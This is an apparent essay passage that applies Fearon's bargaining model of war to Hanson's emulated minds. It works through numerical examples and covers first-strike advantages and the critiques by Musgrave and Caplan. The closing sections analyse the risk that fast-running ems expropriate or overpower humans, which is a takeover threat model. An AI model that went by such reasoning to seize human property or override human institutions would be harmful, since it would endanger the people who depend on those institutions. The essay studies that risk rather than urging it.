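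More generally, let the prize be worth 1, let p be the chance that side A wins, and let a and b be the costs of war to sides A and B. War is worth p − a to A, so A will accept no less. War is worth 1 − p − b to B, so B will let A have at most p + b. Both sides prefer a peaceful settlement to fighting if it gives A between p − a and p + b, which is called the bargaining range.

Suppose p is 0.5. If war costs each side 0.25, both prefer any settlement that gives A between 0.25 and 0.75 to war. If backups and cheap soldiers cut the cost to 0.05 each, the range shrinks to between 0.45 and 0.55. Some range remains as long as war costs something. These numbers, like the others applied to ems below, are illustrations. Fearon also shows that the range is wider when leaders dislike gambling, so if Hanson was right in 1994 that evolution favours roughly logarithmic values, ems would have more room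 to settle than these figures suggest.

Rational leaders can still fail to agree on a deal that both sides prefer to war if they disagree about who would win. In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan knew more about both armies but could not use this knowledge to win concessions, because the Russians had no reason to believe boasts and explaining the plan of attack might have ruined it.

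This kind of disagreement is more likely to lead to war when the expected losses from fighting are small. Suppose each side thinks it has a 0.6 chance of winning. If each expects to lose 0.25 of the disputed prize's value by fighting, A insists on at least 0.35 of the prize and B will concede up to 0.65, so they can settle easily. If each expects to lose only 0.05, A insists on at least 0.55 and B will concede at most 0.45, so they fight.

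Ems have a tool that might have helped the Japanese, which Hanson calls a "safe". Two ems each put in a spur, the spurs talk freely, and only one bit of information comes out. A general could show a rival's spur the whole war plan, and the spur could report only "concede" or "don't concede" before it ended. Hanson describes safes as a way for one em to persuade another without revealing a secret, and using them in diplomacy is an extension of his idea. A safe would keep the plan from leaking, but the general could still lie, so the rival's spur would have to judge whether the plan and the weapons in it were real, in a world where convincing simulations are common.

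Even a complete account of these conditions would not let us predict which crises end in war. Erik Gartzke argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a tossed coin came up heads.

### Striking first

Two sides can agree completely about the odds and still fight if attacking first gives a big enough advantage. Fearon compares them to two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise to leave him alone.

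Let f be A's chance of winning if it strikes first, and s its chance if B strikes first. A keeps the peace only if its share is at least f − a, and B keeps the peace only if A's share is at most s + b. Both conditions can hold only if the gap between A's two chances, f − s, is no greater than the two sides' combined losses from fighting, a + b.

Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.7 if it attacks first and 0.3 if B does, a gap of 0.4. With war costs of 0.25 each, neither side gains by attacking as long as A's share of the prize is between 0.45 and 0.55. With costs of 0.05 each, A would attack unless it had at least 0.65, and B would attack if A had more than 0.35, so no division of the prize keeps both at peace. Lower war costs, which could only narrow the range before, can now eliminate it.

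The fragility of em cities affects both sides of this inequality. If a few bombs can wreck a city, a surprise attack could destroy its forces and government together, which widens the gap. But a victim that hits back can do the same to the attacker, which raises the costs. If fragility pushed A's chances to 0.9 and 0.1, a settlement would require costs of at least 0.4 for each side.

Weapons outside the cities would do much to prevent war, because an attacker could not eliminate them by destroying the city. If they brought A's chance of winning to 0.55 when it struck first and 0.45 when it struck second, even costs of 0.05 each would leave one possible settlement, an equal split. Ems could staff such bases cheaply with stored crews who ran only when needed. Messages between the capital and a base 1,000 kilometres away would be delayed by a few subjective seconds, which would make the base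 a poor place to design a product but would hardly matter for an order to retaliate.

Speed helps the defender too, at least against missiles. A missile that takes half an hour to arrive gives a kilo-em about three subjective weeks of warning. The launch machinery would still work at its ordinary pace, but the government would have far longer than a human president to decide whether the attack was real. A bomb hidden in the city, or an attack through its computer network, would give no warning.

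Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause wars on their own. Even in July 1914, when European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first, he finds none who thought that one side would always want to attack, however they settled their disputes. He thinks these advantages more plausibly narrow the bargaining range and make other problems harder to solve. Stephen Van Evera found clear support in the data for the idea that war is more common when attack is easier, but Fearon examined wars between European states in *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* (2013) and called the support "decidedly mixed".

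Powell (2006) traces first-strike wars and preventive wars to the same cause, a large and rapid shift in power. In a preventive war, a declining side attacks because it expects a worse deal later. Monthly doubling could shift power between em cities quickly by the calendar but slowly for kilo-ems. If one city doubles every four weeks and an equal rival every five, the first is twice as large after twenty weeks, which kilo-ems would experience as about 380 years, with plenty of time to renegotiate. Goldstein cites another argument of Fearon's, that rational sides can often bargain their way through a gradual shift. Steady growth should therefore worry em diplomats less than a sudden breakthrough, such as a way to hack a rival's computers.

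### What Musgrave thinks Hanson missed

The political scientist Paul Musgrave's complaint about the length of the war passage is part of a broader criticism that the book is "altogether too optimistic" because Hanson does not seriously consider how failures of coordination, agency and negotiation could lead to war, predation and extortion. Musgrave thinks ems would fight for things Hanson says they care about, namely status, their clans and their intellectual property. He thinks that esteem, loyalty and property are hard to divide, which makes war more likely, and that ems might fight as the Greeks fought the Trojans.

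The possibility of war could also produce central authorities with the power to organise violence. Musgrave says we would then need a theory of the state to replace the more or less anarcho-libertarian one he thinks Hanson imagines. Engineers might try to avoid this by making ems strongly pro-social. But a single predatory em that could copy itself might upset such a society, and the population might end up as a mixture of peaceful and predatory ems.

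Fearon's article answers the point about indivisible stakes well. Most disputes have many parts, and states can pay each other or link one issue to another. The United States bought Louisiana and Alaska, and Mafia families have used lotteries to allocate construction contracts. Intellectual property is especially easy to share, since its owner can license it. Copying also makes some stakes easier to divide. An em Helen could live in both Sparta and Troy if she agreed to be copied, though Menelaus might still object to a copy of her living in Troy.

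Status is harder to bargain over, because two clans cannot both rank first. Fearon grants that leaders often cannot use compromises that are possible in theory. France and Prussia went to war after a dispute over the Spanish throne, and alternating kings would have broken too many conventions to be workable at home. Ems who care about honour might reject a lottery for similar reasons. Hanson's 2001 essay also lists ethnic division among the few things known to make war within a nation more likely, and a city of large, proud clans would be divided in a similar way. Musgrave is right that this deserved more than a short passage.

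He is less fair about the state. Hanson argues that strong central rulers are more feasible among ems, since a ruler can run faster than everyone else, fill sensitive posts with spurs and use safes to reassure wary citizens. Hanson also discusses surveillance, including police spurs that search private data and report only crimes. These measures would help a city suppress a rebellion, but they do little about war between cities, which still have no authority above them. They also worsen the agency problem that worries Musgrave. A ruler with copies stored safely abroad loses little in a war that ruins the city, and so has a narrower bargaining range than the citizens do.

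Hanson describes several defences against a predatory em. Legal liability gives clans a reason to watch their members. A rogue em also can't multiply until someone supplies it with hardware. Finally, an em in an unusual situation suspects it is in a simulation, so it behaves especially loyally.

That last defence, meant to guard against rogue individuals, could also help a government wage war. An order to destroy a foreign city is so unusual that an em officer might suspect a simulated loyalty test and so have a strong reason to obey, where a human officer might refuse. The simulations would catch traitors, but they could also remove one of the last checks on a government that had decided to attack.

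### Ems against humans

Ordinary humans could not defend themselves against ems for long, and they would own a great deal worth taking. Hanson hopes ems would treat them as we treat retirees. In a passage Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson says that we do not kill retirees and take their property, partly because this would threaten the legal, financial and political systems we all rely on, and partly because we have social ties to them. Ems might hold back for the same reasons if they kept up social ties with humans and shared with them the institutions that keep peace among ems.

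Caplan objects that ems have so much time to change their minds. In his review at Econlib, he supposes that each generation of ems has only a 0.5% chance of expropriating humanity, and concludes that the chance per human year is around 40%. That figure requires about a hundred generations per human year, or one every ten subjective years for kilo-ems. If a generation instead lasts 25 subjective years, there are forty per human year, and the chance is about 18%.

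If the risk of conflict is r per generation, the chance of at least one conflict over n generations is 1 − (1 − r)^n. At a much smaller risk of 0.1% per generation, that chance is about 63% for kilo-ems over 25 objective years, in which they go through a thousand generations. Over an em era of one or two years, they go through only 40 to 80 generations, and the chance is between 4 and 8%. Caplan is right that small risks compound, but the total risk depends heavily on how long the era lasts.

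The formula also assumes that every generation carries the same risk, whatever happened before. Caplan thinks the risk would rise. In *Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, published on Bet On It, he argues that within a few generations ems would develop a separate identity and social network, while humans became rentiers who contributed nothing. Hanson expects a division between ems who remember the human era and those who do not.

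Other considerations reduce the figure. Em generations would mostly be new copies from the same thousand clans, working under many of the same leaders, so their risks of conflict would be far from independent. We may also be unsure what the risk per generation is. If it is equally likely to be zero or 0.2%, the average is still 0.1%, but the chance of conflict over a thousand generations falls from 63% to 43%.

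Caplan does not expect this war, because he thinks employers would choose docile people to emulate and that such ems would pose no serious threat. But he argues that Hanson, who expects ems to be psychologically human, should be much more worried.

Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* (Overcoming Bias) that Caplan had read him as offering more reassurance than he could. He had called the survival of humans as retirees "a reasonable hope", which is quite different from telling people not to worry, and he could say little about what would follow the em era. He did not dispute the arithmetic, so Caplan asked again at Econlib (2016) whether the argument was wrong and, if so, why. Hanson's best available answer is that the em era would be short, but this only postpones the problem if ems or their successors are still around afterwards.

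Hanson defends shared institutions more fully in *Baum on Age of Em*, his reply to Baum. He points out that less intelligent people have usually kept their wealth, which was often great, and that retirees control a lot of wealth despite being physically, mentally and socially weaker than workers. But retirees vote, their children love them, and they live among people who expect to retire one day. Hanson concedes that ems do not expect to retire as humans, but says retired ems would be vulnerable in similar ways.

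The prospect of losses in a war would do little to deter ems from attacking humans. Goldstein, who applies Fearon's model to conflict between humans and AI, limits his analysis to AI with roughly human-level power, because a far stronger side can win with almost no losses. He compares this to people stepping on anthills. Humans facing a trillion fast ems would therefore depend almost entirely on the institutions for protection, and a war between em cities could break those institutions. A city fighting for its survival might seize the property of its human investors to pay for weapons, even if its residents were not hostile to humans and had respected their property for a thousand subjective years.
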